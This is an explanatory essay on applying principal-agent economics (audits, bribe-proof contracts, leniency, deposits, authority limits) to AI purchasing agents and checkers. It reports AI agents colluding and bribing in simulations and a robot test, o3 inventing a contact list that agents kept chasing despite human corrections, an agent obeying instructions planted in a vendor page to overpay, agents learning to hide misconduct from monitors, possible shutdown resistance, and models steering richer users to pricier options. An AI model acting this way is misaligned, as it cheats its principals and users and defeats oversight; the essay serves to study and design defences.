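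By the same reasoning, the quotes that the subagent rejected are worth keeping, but its note justifying the purchase is worth very little if it could have written one that justified any price equally persuasively. Holmström's test identifies which signals are useful, but the firm still has to decide whether a useful signal is worth its cost.

### Supervision through several layers

Supervisors may slack too. If each layer of supervisors passes on 90% of the control it receives, five layers pass on 59%. A firm that would catch half of all bribes by checking directly would then catch about 30%, and the rent needed to deter a bribe of 100 would rise from 100 to 239. Economists have used this kind of arithmetic to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

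In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz derived loss of control from the choices of workers and supervisors who prefer to avoid effort, instead of assuming it. They found that it limits a firm's size only under some kinds of supervision. If workers can tell when someone is watching, they have no reason to work at other times, and the loss can build up from layer to layer. If they can't tell, even occasional checks give them a reason to work all the time, and extra layers need not limit the firm's size. A firm with several layers of AI agents therefore has good reason to make its audits look like ordinary work.

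### What changes when the delegate is software

An AI agent's dealings pass through channels that its operator can record, unlike a human buyer's conversation with a supplier over lunch. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action, handoff and intermediate output under identities precise enough to tell one running copy of an agent from another. Such logs preserve the evidence, though reading them remains a problem, as Rauba and colleagues argued.

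Repeating the work is a bigger novelty. A manager can't rerun a human buyer's decision without the supplier's phone call, but a firm can give fresh copies of the subagent the same quotes, with and without the supplier's messages, and compare the prices they accept. A single rerun is weak evidence because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent can behave differently each time even when it starts from the same state. But if 18 of 20 copies accept the price after reading the messages and none of 20 accepts it without them, the firm has strong evidence that the messages influenced the subagent. AI reviewers could also lower c a great deal, and if they are reliable, the firm could end up in the bottom row of the table.

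AI agents are harder for people to review than human staff because they produce work faster than people can check it. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers over-trust automated output, start approving requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. All this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Reviewers also need the authority to pause the work, withdraw an agent's tools and undo what it has done, because noticing a problem doesn't by itself stop it. Reid and colleagues give an example from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They looked for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist, and stopped only when a human ended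 the search.

Opaque reasoning also lowers p, the chance that misconduct is both found and traced to the delegate, by making it harder to trace. A model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows, although Reid and colleagues still think it is one of the best things to examine. They also warn that further training could push models towards more efficient ways of reasoning that people can't read. And when harm comes from many individually reasonable steps by different agents, there is no single culprit to find, even with a perfect log.

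### Samples, full review and approvals

Reviewing every purchase can catch fewer bribes than checking a random sample, because a rushed reviewer misses more. To use invented figures, suppose a firm makes 100 purchases a day and its only reviewer catches 80% of bribes when checking 50 purchases but 30% when checking all 100. The probability of catching a bribe, p, is then 0.4 with random checks on half the purchases and 0.3 with full review. Because of this risk, Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the firm should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

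The firm can estimate p by slipping known bad cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues suggest. In the purchasing example, it could insert fake orders at inflated prices. This measures detection only for tricks the firm has already thought of, so the true p is probably lower than the estimate.

Approvals concentrate supervision where the stakes are high. The best p rises with the square root of the bribe. At c = 400, it is worth catching a quarter of cases when the bribe is 25, half when it is 100, and all of them when it is 400. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send a human anything irreversible, novel or high in impact. Requiring approval before money leaves can also prevent a loss, whereas an audit may only reveal who caused it.

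In one example, a procurement agent has authority to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Nobody was disloyal, but requiring approval just before the deal would still have caught the error. However, a subagent serving the supplier can avoid approvals by splitting a large order into several small ones that don't need them. Random audits of the small orders are the obvious remedy, so most firms will want both approvals and audits.

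### When the supplier's logs are out of reach

All of this assumes the firm can see both ends of the conversation. Reid and colleagues divide agent systems by how much governance the parties share. In their simplest case, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect them all. When several organisations work under agreed rules, as in a marketplace, each organisation's logs cover only its own systems. The open internet may have no shared rules, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty there as potentially hostile.

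The purchasing subagent will usually be dealing with a supplier outside the organization, and the supplier holds the evidence from its own side of the deal. A marketplace could require both sides to use verified identities and to sign records of what their agents did, in a shared log that shows any tampering. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it commits the supplier to one version of events. The marketplace could also impose a cooling-off period, so that the human principal has time to object to a deal the agents made quickly.

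Some misconduct is visible only across many firms. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for communicating, so reading messages would have revealed nothing. The sellers also had little reason to look for collusion, since their customers were paying for it. To address this kind of collusion, Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to require monitoring and to watch for prices that move together.

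### Choosing how many agents to watch

The quality of supervision also depends on how many agents the principal supervises. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) studies a principal who chooses a team's size and its rewards. The principal can't see the agents' costly effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a reward for each unit measured. The noise grows faster than the team does. The agents dislike variable pay, so a noisier measure makes strong rewards more expensive to offer.

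When the measure gets noisier, a principal with a team of fixed size should weaken the rewards. Ray shows that a principal who can also change the size of the team should make much of the adjustment that way. In an example worked from Ray's formulas, the variance of the noise rises with the square of team size, and the best team has ten agents who each receive half the value of an extra unit. If the measure then becomes four times as noisy, a principal who must keep ten agents should cut the reward to a fifth, while one who can change the team should use five agents and leave the reward at half. The reward stays constant only if the noise is a power function of team size. With the other forms that Ray allows, it falls, but by less than with a fixed team.

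Ray then adds an AI supervisor that can spend resources to measure output more accurately. Its pay also depends on the team's measured output, and since it too dislikes variable pay, it has a reason to measure well. With the power-function noise, the supervisor is worth having only if it allows the principal to run a larger team. For a team of fixed size, the supervisor isn't worth having when measurement is already very good or so poor that motivating the supervisor costs too much. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers, which counts against using a cheap model to check an expensive one.

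Ray didn't test any of this on AI agents. The results depend on the agents disliking variable rewards, which Ray justifies partly by noting that a very low payoff could use up an agent's budget and shut it down. The model also has no bribes, so the supervisor's only temptation is to spend too little on measuring. Still, running fewer agents when they are hard to watch seems sensible even without those assumptions, since it is much easier for a firm to remove a subagent than to design a better reward.

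### What the market leaves uncontrolled

A firm choosing its own p counts only its own costs, but a disloyal agent can also harm other firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a whole economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent's objective includes both the score and its firm's profit, perhaps because the profit pays for its computing.

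Price changes limit the diversion of capacity somewhat. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to return to it.

But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income but doesn't affect the agents' scores. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score, and the agents divert more. With one set of illustrative values, agents could divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Each firm treats the risk as given when it decides how much AI to install, so firms install too much in the version with a single industry. In the version with two industries, one of them may install too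 little.

Pinter finds that, given the common risk, firms could be buying either too little checking or too much. Without that risk, they would buy slightly too much. This is because when every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and tempts the agents back to pursuing their scores. Moving a little of every firm's spending from AI capacity to checking does help, because useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall.

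Estimates of how much agents will divert are mostly guesswork. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to suggest values. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with the common risk adding almost nothing. Low diversion was largely the language models' own assumption, so this is weak evidence that the problem is small. Prices also stop restraining an agent if it cares only about its score.

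### Whether control breeds disloyalty

The best-known objection to close supervision is that it can undermine the loyalty it is meant to protect. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, Bruno Frey (1993) argued that monitoring makes slacking riskier, but workers who thought their employer trusted them may take it as a breach of that trust and work less.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found this reaction in the laboratory. One player received 120 points and chose how many to give to a second player, the principal, who received double that amount. The principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free. Players gave an average of 17.5 points when principals required at least 10, and 23 when principals left the choice free. They seemed to react to the distrust rather than to the minimum itself, since they didn't hold back in the same way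 when the experimenters imposed it.

Later experiments make the effect look less serious. *Hidden costs of control* (Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment four times and found the hidden costs were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. *Legitimacy of Control* (Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, 2011) found smaller costs when the control applied to more than one person or protected something the principal already owned. A firm's audits of its purchases usually meet both conditions. Frey expected the damage mainly in personal relationships and thought monitoring would raise effort in distant ones. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, principals restricted what the other player could do, which isn't quite the same as checking afterwards what they did.

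A subagent started for one purchase has no history of trust with its principal that an audit could betray. It might still imitate the resentment in the human writing it learned from, but only experiments with AI agents can show whether it does. Monitoring can also backfire more directly. Reid and colleagues warn that if a monitor's verdicts are used to train an agent, the agent may learn to hide its misconduct, for instance by passing coded messages, instead of stopping it. They therefore recommend keeping the monitor's scores, and the content of the agents' messages to one another, out of anything used to train the agents.

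## The case for contracts that make side deals unprofitable

The more a firm relies on its checking agent's reports, the more a supplier gains by buying that agent's silence. Economists who study collusion inside organisations therefore focus on the side deal. A supplier and a checker will agree to one only if both gain from it, and a collusion-proof contract ensures that at least one of them would not.

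### What an honest report has to earn

Jean Tirole's 1986 article on collusion in organisations introduced the model that much later work builds on. It has a principal, an agent who does the productive work, and a supervisor who knows more about that work than the principal does. In the purchasing example, the firm is the principal, the checking agent is the supervisor, and the supplier takes the place of Tirole's productive agent. Events happen in this order:

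1. The firm fixes what it will pay for each result and each report.
2. The supplier learns whether its costs are high or low.
3. The checker either finds evidence of those costs or finds nothing, and the supplier knows which.
4. The supplier may offer the checker a side payment.
5. The checker shows the evidence to the firm or claims to have found nothing. It can hide evidence but can't forge it.

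The supplier would pay the checker to suppress only proof that costs are low, because the firm could use that proof to insist on paying less. If the checker finds nothing, it has no evidence to suppress. If it finds that costs are high, the supplier wants the firm to know, because that justifies the price.

If the proof would lower the price by 100, concealing it is worth 100 to the supplier. Side payments usually lose value because the parties have to disguise them or pay in a form worth less than cash to the recipient. If 80% of a payment's value reaches the checker, the checker can't receive more than 80, so a firm that pays at least 80 for the proof can't be outbid. In general, the reward must be at least kS, where S is what concealment is worth to the supplier and k is the share of a side payment's value that reaches the checker.

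*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the version with a given loss on side payments to Tirole's later paper (1992). It also shows that a supervisor's dislike of risk can produce such a loss, and that k then changes with the amount at stake.

A reward of 80 leaves the firm only 20 of the 100 it saves, but offering a corruptible checker less would be worse. If the reward were 50, the supplier could pay a bribe of slightly more than 62.50, the checker would receive slightly more than 50, and the firm would never see the proof. Tirole's general result is that the principal loses nothing by using only collusion-proof contracts, because it can achieve by paying the other two parties directly whatever it could achieve by letting them bribe each other.

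The result depends on the checker being unable to forge evidence. In Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper behind the article, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can understate the number, while the principal sees only that the worker delivered something. No matter how the principal ties pay to the report, the engineer and the worker will choose whichever report brings in the most money and share it, so the principal might as well not hire the engineer. A language model can write a false report as easily as a true one. A firm should therefore reward its checker for evidence the checker couldn't have made up, such as a lower quote the supplier signed for another customer, rather than for an opinion that the price looks high.

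The supplier could also approach the checker earlier and pay it not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added such deals to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. Suppose, using invented figures, that looking costs the checker 5 and turns up the proof half the time. The supplier would pay up to 50 for a promise not to look. The checker would receive 40 of that and also save 5, so the reward has to rise from 80 to 90. If looking turns up the proof only one time in ten, the reward has to be 130. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore these early deals when checking is likely to produce information cheaply. This finding favors AI checkers, which can read a long document for very little money.

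### Making the deal smaller or harder to strike

Since the reward has to cover kS, the firm can save money by reducing k. Tirole observed that people in hierarchies mostly exchange favours rather than money, because money leaves evidence. Workers avoid striking or complaining when their foreman is helpful, and defence contractors hire officials who dealt with them. Courts don't enforce these bargains, so they often depend on the parties meeting again. Tirole therefore expected organisations to keep some relationships short, which is how he explained the use of outside consultants and anonymous journal referees.

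A firm can do the same very cheaply with AI agents by assigning a new checker to each purchase. The agents in Cahyono's experiment exchanged leniency over repeated meetings, and agents that meet only once would have less chance to develop this pattern. But if every checker is a copy of the same model, one copy may return a favour that another received, so changing checkers may reduce collusion less than the firm expects.

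Tirole also expected organisations to restrict what supervisors can hand out. A supervisor who divides a fixed bonus among several workers can't be generous to all of them, although he can still favour some. By the same logic, a firm could ask its checker to rank ten purchases from best to worst value instead of passing or failing each one. The extreme case is an impersonal rule, such as always taking the lowest of three quotes. This leaves the checker no favours to sell, but it also prevents the firm from using what the checker knows. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues nearly the opposite, that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, provided that collusion lowers the organisation's surplus and takes place under asymmetric information.

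The firm can also reduce S. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulatory capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), where a regulator may come to protect the industry it oversees. Their answer is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain from regulation, in part by giving regulated companies weaker incentives to cut costs. A company on a fixed price keeps all the money it saves, so it gains a lot if the regulator hides its low costs. If the price follows its costs, the company has less to hide, but also less reason to be efficient. A firm that agreed to pay its supplier's documented costs plus a margin might cut the value of concealment from 100 to 50, and the checker's reward from 80 to 40, but then find that the supplier's costs gradually rose.

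In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group has more power when it benefits from the principal knowing less about the industry, so regulation doesn't simply go to whichever group will pay the most for it. A supplier that wants to keep the firm from learning that its price is high is therefore a bigger danger than a rival that would pay to expose that price.

A briber may also not know how large a bribe the monitor would accept. In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang study a criminal who can bribe a monitor to destroy evidence. They ask whether the principal could gain by secretly varying the monitor's pay, so that the criminal can't tell how much to offer.

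Suppose a supplier gains 60 from a hidden overcharge but pays a penalty of 40 if the checker reports it. The checker always notices the overcharge. If it takes a bribe, it keeps the bribe but has an even chance of losing its pay premium. With a known premium of 120, the checker expects to lose 60 by taking a bribe, so it won't accept less than that, and the supplier is left with no gain. Now suppose the firm secretly pays a premium of 120 to six checkers in ten and nothing to the rest. Offering 60 still leaves the supplier with nothing. Only four checkers in ten would accept a token bribe, and the others would report the overcharge, so the supplier's expected gain is again zero (0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40). Overcharging is still unprofitable, but the average premium falls from 120 to 72. With many different premium levels, the average could fall to about 47.

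Some checkers in this scheme would accept almost any bribe, but the scheme works because the supplier can't tell which ones, and a refusal is expensive for the supplier. This secrecy may be hard to maintain with language models. A checker that knows its own pay may reveal it when the supplier asks, much as Li and Shi's car-selling agent revealed the owner's lowest price. If the firm hides each checker's pay from the checker too, every checker will judge offers by the average premium, and the supplier will again know what to offer.

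### A second auditor, or none

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) models a principal with two auditors. The internal one may collude with the manager it audits, while the external one is honest but costs more. The principal can use the external auditor occasionally to keep the internal one honest.

In the purchasing example, suppose an external auditor reviews one in ten of the purchases for which the checker reports finding nothing, and always discovers hidden proof. Concealment is then worth 90 to the supplier, of which 72 can reach the checker. If the checker must also pay 200 when the auditor exposes it, it expects to lose 20, so a reward of 52 for reporting proof is enough. The firm pays that reward only when the checker finds proof, but it pays the auditor even when nothing is wrong. If proof turns up in 5% of purchases, the smaller reward saves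 the firm an average of 1.40 per purchase, so each external audit has to cost less than about 15 to be worthwhile as a deterrent. If the checker has nothing to lose, each audit has to cost less than about 4. The auditor will stay honest only if the supplier neither chooses nor pays it.

The calculations so far assume that every checker would take a profitable bribe. *On the Optimality of Allowing Collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) drops this assumption, which weakens the case for preventing every side deal. As with rents, the principal ends up paying checkers who would have been honest without the payment.

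With a reward of 80, the firm keeps 20 each time a checker finds the proof. With no reward and 30% of checkers corruptible, it keeps an average of 70. Tolerating the bribes is cheaper unless more than 80% of checkers are corruptible. In general, the firm should tolerate bribes when the corruptible share is smaller than k, the share of a side payment that reaches the checker. If only 20% reaches the checker, a reward of 20 is enough, and the firm should pay it once more than one checker in five is corruptible.

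Copies of one AI model tend to be honest or corrupt together, so with AI checkers the 30% may instead be the chance that nearly all of them will take the bribe. The average loss is the same, but the firm could lose the proof in every purchase at once. But the firm can also offer a few copies a test bribe and learn something about the rest, which no employer can do with human staff.

### Turning colluders against each other

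Competition authorities rarely have a supervisor inside a price-fixing cartel, so they try to recruit one of its members. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment and the others are fined. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Some countries also pay individual whistleblowers a share of the fines, and American experience suggests that this brings in many more good tips.

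Immunity for the first agent to confess breaks up a side deal only if the agents distrust each other, but adding a large enough reward removes that condition. Suppose that two agents each gain 50 from a deal and each face a 10% chance of a fine of 200, so each can expect to net 30 if both keep quiet. A confession ends the deal and earns the confessor nothing except immunity, so an agent that trusts its partner will stay quiet. But if the partner confesses, a silent agent pays the 200, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first and escaping the fine. Confessing becomes the better choice once an agent thinks its partner is more than about 23% likely to confess. Adding a reward of 40 for the first to confess makes confessing better whatever the partner does.

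Even the reward might not work if the agents are two copies of one model. If each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it may see only two possible outcomes: both stay quiet and gain 30 each, or both confess and lose 80 each on average.

Idowu and colleagues suggest how an AI platform could use these ideas. The first agent to abandon a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and agents that confessed later would get progressively less leniency. The platform could also pay bounties to participants that report others, or run agents whose only job is to look for coordination. They also describe a proposal by Banerjee that promises extra revenue to the first pricing algorithm to undercut its rivals, payable only if the rivals retaliate with price cuts. If it works as intended, prices fall to the competitive level at once and the platform never has to pay.

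These proposals depend on identifying who is responsible for the collusion. Investigators can usually trace a human cartel to particular decisions by particular people. With AI agents, coordination may emerge from training without anyone planning it, and Idowu and colleagues doubt that an agent could choose to report collusion if it doesn't internally represent its own behavior as collusion. An agent's report may also be hard to verify if it is a summary or a probability instead of documents.

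Offering immunity for confessions also requires agents to have a lasting identity. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that responds to a sanction against "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. No accepted standard determines whether this is the same agent. An agent that its operator can reset or copy has little reason to fear a record of past offences, and so little reason to confess in exchange for immunity. Rewards for reporting also create a risk that agents will take turns colluding and reporting each other.

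### An experiment with deposits and informers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, built a scheme that avoids some of these problems by taking the money in advance. They designed it for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, where collusion can look like an ordinary error and the damage may be irreversible. The rules are as follows:

- Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves, unless the manager has established that it colluded.
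- An agent that wants to report a collusive plan pays a reporting deposit of the same size and must report before the plan causes any damage.
- The manager watches the accused agents. If they act as the informer predicted, they lose their honesty deposits and the informer receives them. If they don't, the informer loses its reporting deposit.
- Only the first valid report earns a reward.

With n colluders and an honesty deposit of D, the informer gains (n − 1)D. Liu and colleagues want this to be at least what a colluder could earn by staying in the deal. Their hardest case is a pair that splits all the available work equally, so D must be at least half the number of tasks times the profit per task.

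Because the reward comes out of the colluders' deposits, an owner can't make money by having its own agents collude and report each other. Colluders could discourage informing by demanding deposits from one another, which an informer would forfeit. To counter this, Liu and colleagues hide the informer's identity with a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. In their ten-agent system, they put an outsider's chance of identifying the informer at one in ten. But only the colluders knew about the plan, so if there were two of them, the one that didn't report knows that the other did.

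The scheme assumes an honest manager and independent agents that care about their earnings and follow the rules unless they would earn more by breaking them. Liu and colleagues tested it in a simulation in which ten agents chose among 1,000 tasks worth 100 each. Groups of two to five colluded, either by letting each other take the best tasks or by having one member block the others' way. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the reported collusion rates. A higher temperature setting makes a model's choices more random.

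| Honesty deposit | Full scheme | With one part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% for all models at temperature 0 | |
| 500 | ChatGPT 53% | ChatGPT 67% without informer rewards |
| 1,000 | Gemini 0% at temperature 0; DeepSeek 63% | DeepSeek 85% without anonymity |
| 2,000 | DeepSeek falls to about 0% at temperature 0 | |
| 2,500 | DeepSeek falls below 5% at temperature 0.5 | |
| 3,000–4,000 | Near 0% for all models at temperature 1 | |
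| 4,000 | | DeepSeek 53% without informer rewards |

Larger deposits clearly went with less collusion, and both the rewards and the anonymity seemed to help. The odd result is in the last row, where, without informer rewards, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again once the deposit passed 3,000 and reached 53% at 4,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that punishment can't deter collusion for long unless informers also gain. A lack of informers could explain a high rate at every deposit, since nobody would trigger the penalty, but not why a larger penalty would bring collusion back. This result comes from one model in one version of the scheme, but it suggests that DeepSeek wasn't simply comparing payoffs.

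The size of the deposits raises a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 and consider this consistent with their theory. But with 1,000 tasks at 100 each, the formula for the hardest case gives 50,000 if the tasks cost nothing to carry out, and more than 2,000 unless the profit per task is 4 or less. The formula is deliberately cautious, so 2,000 may be enough to make collusion unprofitable. But the models may also have behaved better just because the rules mentioned a penalty for colluding.

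Other results depend more on the set-up. Agents completed 70.5% of tasks without collusion and 62.3% when two colluders blocked the others, and the figure returned to about 70.5% with the scheme in place. But the experimenters had assigned one agent to be the informer, so these runs show the effect of a report without showing how often agents would make one. Liu and colleagues also claim that their scheme achieved a perfect score on eight sets of test questions, in a comparison with two rival defences. The rivals had to recover from attacks in progress, whereas the perfect score depends on the attacks never starting. An agent that someone has deliberately turned against the system may attack anyway, and Liu and colleagues accept that their scheme may be less effective against irrational or malicious agents.

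Another test of the scheme used a small robot car and two robot arms that competed for red blocks. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm, and the car even invited bids from both. With the scheme, the models declined to collude, and several volunteered to inform.

### The same sum without informers

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a market where agents with different owners trade under rules recorded on a public blockchain. Every agent lodges a stake, and the market confiscates part of it after proven misconduct. Their condition for deterring a single agent is

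detection probability × stake × share confiscated > profit from misconduct.

When the market confiscates the whole stake, the calculation is the same as the efficiency-wage calculation for an agent that keeps its bribe, with the stake replacing the rent. A profit of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of detection again require a stake of 1,000, or 2,000 if the market takes only half. Liu and colleagues' formula contains no detection probability because it relies on one colluder reporting the other. If two colluders would each earn 100 from a deal, a deposit of 100 is enough for one to gain as much by reporting the other as by going through with the deal. Relying on informers could therefore reduce the deposit from 1,000 to 100, but only if one of the colluders comes forward.

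AgentCity is less effective against small conspiracies. It looks for groups of agents that vote suspiciously alike, and Ruan and Zhang concede that it may miss groups below a certain size. Their planned test uses a bloc of five, while a bribed checker and a supplier are only two. The stake condition is also still theoretical. Ruan and Zhang preregistered their experiments but had not yet chosen the main language model to run them on.

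Ruan and Zhang apply the same reasoning to the humans who judge misconduct. Each judge stakes an equal share of the project's value, so with seven judges, bribing the five needed for a decision costs about 71% of that value. The paper calls such bribery irrational, but it would still be profitable for someone who could extract 80% of the value.

### Deposits from agents that own nothing

A subagent has no money, so someone else has to put up its deposit. If the purchasing subagent and the checker both belong to the firm, the firm would pay the deposits to itself and confiscate its own money. The deposit is then only a number in the agents' instructions, as it was in Liu and colleagues' simulation. It can influence an agent that tries to keep the number high, but the firm could subtract points for misconduct without calling them a deposit.

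A deposit puts real money at stake when the agent belongs to someone else. In AgentCity, the penalties fall on the human owner, and every tool or subagent that an agent creates inherits that owner. The agent may be indifferent to the loss, but a vendor with 1,000 at stake has a reason to test its checker against bribes before renting it out, and to withdraw it if it starts taking bribes. Ruan and Zhang point out that an owner willing to lose the money can carry on until the market catches them.

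This arrangement also works better when agents can be copied or reset, because the owner has to put up another deposit for each new copy and doesn't get the old deposit back. The firm pays for this protection through the vendor's prices. If planted instructions fool an otherwise honest agent in 2% of purchases and each failure costs the vendor its 1,000 deposit, the vendor will need to charge about 20 more per purchase.

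Rewards for informing also work through the agents' owners, and they require more than one owner. If one vendor supplies both the purchasing agent and the checker, a report by one against the other only moves money between the vendor's own accounts and loses the vendor a customer. With separate vendors, each collects the other's deposit if its own agent reports first. A firm that wants its agents to inform on each other should therefore rent them from different companies.

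## The case for building loyalty into the agent instead of paying for it

Rents and deposits deter a delegate by giving it something to lose. Critics of this approach argue that an AI agent usually has no wealth or career to lose, and that a principal shouldn't want to change that, because an agent that wants nothing can't be bribed. They would rather limit what the agent can do, watch it, and train it to be loyal to its principal.

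### Why pay may have no hold on an AI agent

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an invented example very close to the purchasing subagent. A manufacturer's agent can reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The agent gained nothing from those orders, so a higher salary would not have prevented them.

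Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay has no effect on such an agent, because the agent has no interests of its own to align with the principal's. Its decisions can still go wrong because its written objective is incomplete, as when an agent told to resolve complaints quickly closes them unresolved, or because it relies on sources the principal never sees, such as the vendor's page. The remaining remedies are for people to review the agent's actions and for its designers to build in limits on what it can do.

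They offer a formula for how much to review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors also spread when an agent builds on earlier unreviewed actions, at a rate β. The average cost per action is then

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

When h is below the review cost c, the firm minimizes its costs by leaving a share (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. If c is 10 and β is 1.5, that share is 78% when h is 3 and 8% when h is 8. Once h reaches 10, the firm should review everything. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured h or β in a real deployment.

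Limits on authority matter more as the chain of delegation gets longer. If each handoff loses 3% of what the principal intended, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent receive more authority than the agent that delegated to it. A purchasing subagent that can order only from three approved suppliers, at no more than 5% above last month's price, can't do much for a briber even if it is disloyal.

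Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes a similar argument from law and economics, quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Kolt also cites an objection to making them care, from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. Oliver argues that an AI programmed to value its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to deal with.

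An agent that is indifferent to money needs no rent. If the firm teaches it to want money so that a salary will influence it, bribes will tempt it too, and this mistake could be expensive. With a bribe of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the wage formula implies that the firm must pay a rent of 900 to offset the temptation.

This is a strong argument if the firm can choose its agents' goals, but training may instil goals that nobody intended. Kolt notes research suggesting that AI systems might come to seek power or resist shutdown without anyone designing them to. A firm with such an agent already has the conflict of interest, so paying the agent might help.

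Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. Chief executives who harm shareholders are often disloyal, but AI agents often do harm because they can't do the task. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate the company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar case, and offering it a bonus wouldn't help it learn the policy.

### Doubts about monitoring and enforcement

Kolt also doubts the alternatives to pay. Like Reid and colleagues, Kolt expects human reviewers to struggle to keep up with fast agents. Some work, such as the business decisions in running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. If other AI agents do the monitoring, people may come to trust the whole system too much.

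Enforcement usually means dismissing the delegate, punishing it or damaging its reputation. Shutting down an agent can be expensive for a business that depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Fines, prison and disgrace won't deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. If a designer made the agent value its freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter the agent, the agent would also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

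These objections weaken the case for pay more than the case for monitoring. Monitoring may be expensive and incomplete, but a supervisor can spot an overpriced order in a log whether or not the agent wants anything. Built-in limits don't depend on detection. A payment system that rejects any order above 50,000 rupees does so whether the agent is honest, bribed or confused.

### Dearer flights for richer users

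In the manufacturer's case, someone behind the vendor's page wanted the agent to misbehave. But Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found in *Et Tu, Brute?* that agents often recommend more expensive options to people who seem rich, even though nobody asks them to.

The researchers tested thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families in about 325,000 runs. Each model acted as a personal assistant to 32 invented users, all called Alex, and recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The profiles combined high and low levels of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In some runs the agent could look up the profile, and in others it had to work out the user's circumstances from emails. The researchers then compared the average prices recommended to the 16 richer users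 and the 16 poorer ones. Both groups made the same requests and the prices never changed, so any consistent gap came from how the agent used the personal information.

Eight of the thirteen models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category where they gave enough usable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with a gap between richer and poorer users of $198 per flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, the average flight was $85 more expensive for richer users and $51 cheaper for poorer ones. For insurance, recommendations were $172 a month more expensive for richer users and only $14 cheaper for poorer ones.

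The table shows how the flight gap changed with what five of the models could see.

| Model | Full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $68 | $23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $13 | $5 |

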